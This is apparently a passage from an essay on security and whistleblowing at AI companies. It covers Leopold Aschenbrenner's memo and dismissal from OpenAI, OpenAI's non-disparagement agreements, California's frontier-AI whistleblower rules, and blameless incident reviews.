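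Secrecy and monitoring also make it harder to complain anonymously. Suppose an engineer reports, without giving her name, that a dangerous experiment lacks proper isolation. In an open company of 2,000 people, anyone might have written the report. If the experiment is in a tent of 12, and the access log shows that only three of them opened the relevant file that week, a manager can narrow the likely authors to those three. A company that wants anonymous reports therefore has to forbid people from searching the records for the author, and someone outside the management chain has to check that nobody does.

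### Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI led to the best-known dispute over whether an employee was punished for raising a security concern. Aschenbrenner, who later wrote *Situational Awareness*, worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people. In a June 2024 podcast, he said he had written an internal memo calling the company's protection against foreign theft "egregiously insufficient". Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises his account.

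He first showed the memo to a few colleagues and leaders, who mostly called it helpful. A few weeks later, after what he described as a major security incident, he sent it to a couple of board members. The board then pressed the company's leaders about security. The leaders were unhappy with him, and he received a formal warning. thezvi relays in *OpenAI #8* that the human resources department told him that worrying about Chinese government espionage was racist and unconstructive.

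OpenAI fired him several months later, in spring 2024. The immediate reason was a different document, which contained ideas for future safety and security measures and which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said that he had removed anything sensitive and that sharing such documents was normal at the time. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027–2028, but he thought the company had already made that timeline public. By his account, the company told him that he would have got only a warning if he hadn't written the security memo. A lawyer had also asked whether he and his team were loyal to the company.

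OpenAI said it appreciated his concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation". It also rejected his description of its security. In a statement quoted by CryptoSlate, a spokesperson said the company had dealt with the incident and told its board about it before he joined, but in his account the incident happened while he worked there. The New York Times took him to mean the 2023 theft from the staff forum, so either the newspaper matched his remarks to the wrong incident or one of the accounts is mistaken.

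Both sides agree that he warned the board and that OpenAI later fired him, officially for leaking. Only the company's records could show how much the memo contributed to the firing. A company does need to punish real leaks, and writing a security memo shouldn't give someone permission to share secrets. But colleagues saw only that a man who took a security complaint to the board lost his job within months, and many probably concluded that he was fired for complaining, whether or not that was true. OpenAI could have reduced the damage beforehand by setting clear rules on what researchers may send outside and telling staff that they could take security concerns to the board without receiving a warning.

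### Agreements not to speak

A month after the firing became public, Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, gave up his equity so he could speak freely, according to Fortune (2024).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's equity, that the threat to do so should never have been in its documents, and that he hadn't known about it but should have. OpenAI then dropped the clause and released most former staff from it. The threat could still keep people quiet without being enforced, because someone deciding whether to sign couldn't know that the company wouldn't carry it out.

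That June, current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind called for stronger protection for staff who raise concerns. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, because the laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. Poor protection of model weights is a good example.

### California's whistleblower protections

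California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, partly fills this gap. It bars developers of the largest models from punishing certain employees who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also bars contracts that prevent such reports. Employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

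The law covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices a problem in someone else's system may not qualify. It doesn't protect people who go to the press. The catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

Aschenbrenner might well have failed that test. In mid-2024 Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the New York Times that her company's latest technology probably wouldn't do great harm to society if someone else owned it. An employee writing a memo about weak security at that time would have struggled to show a specific danger on that scale. The argument would be easier to make now, since the companies themselves treat some models as potentially useful for making biological weapons. But the law still does little for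 someone who spots an ordinary weakness early, when it is easiest to fix.

### Reviews without blame

Most security problems at a company begin with someone's mistake rather than a theft or scandal. Engineers often examine these mistakes in a blameless review. The people involved write down what they saw, believed and did, and the group assumes they acted sensibly given what they knew. The group then looks for causes it can change, such as a confusing screen or a missing alarm. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* treats these reviews as a basic part of the job.

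Incident review depends on people volunteering information that makes them look bad. A log may show that an engineer dismissed a warning at 2:14 a.m., but only she can explain that she had already dismissed eleven identical false alarms that night. If she expects to lose her job, she will leave that out, and the company will replace her without fixing the alarm.

In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, compared medication errors in eight hospital units and found that the better-led teams had more errors on record, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report mistakes, not because they made more. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a fall in reported security incidents may mean staff are reporting less, particularly if it comes just after the introduction of new monitoring.

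A blameless review can't cover deliberate theft, but at first an accident may look just like theft. An engineer who mistakenly copies a checkpoint to the wrong storage account will set off the same alarm as someone stealing it. American aviation has a workable rule for such cases. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a regulation and reports it to a NASA programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes, aircraft accidents or deliberate violations. An AI company could similarly promise that a prompt report will count in the engineer's favour, and have someone other than the investigator decide whether she acted on purpose.

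Without such a promise, she has a reason to delete the copy quietly and hope nobody notices. Under "eyes on everything", somebody probably would notice, and the deletion would make her look guiltier. The company still wouldn't learn from the records that the two storage accounts had nearly identical names, which it needs to know before the next person makes the same mistake.
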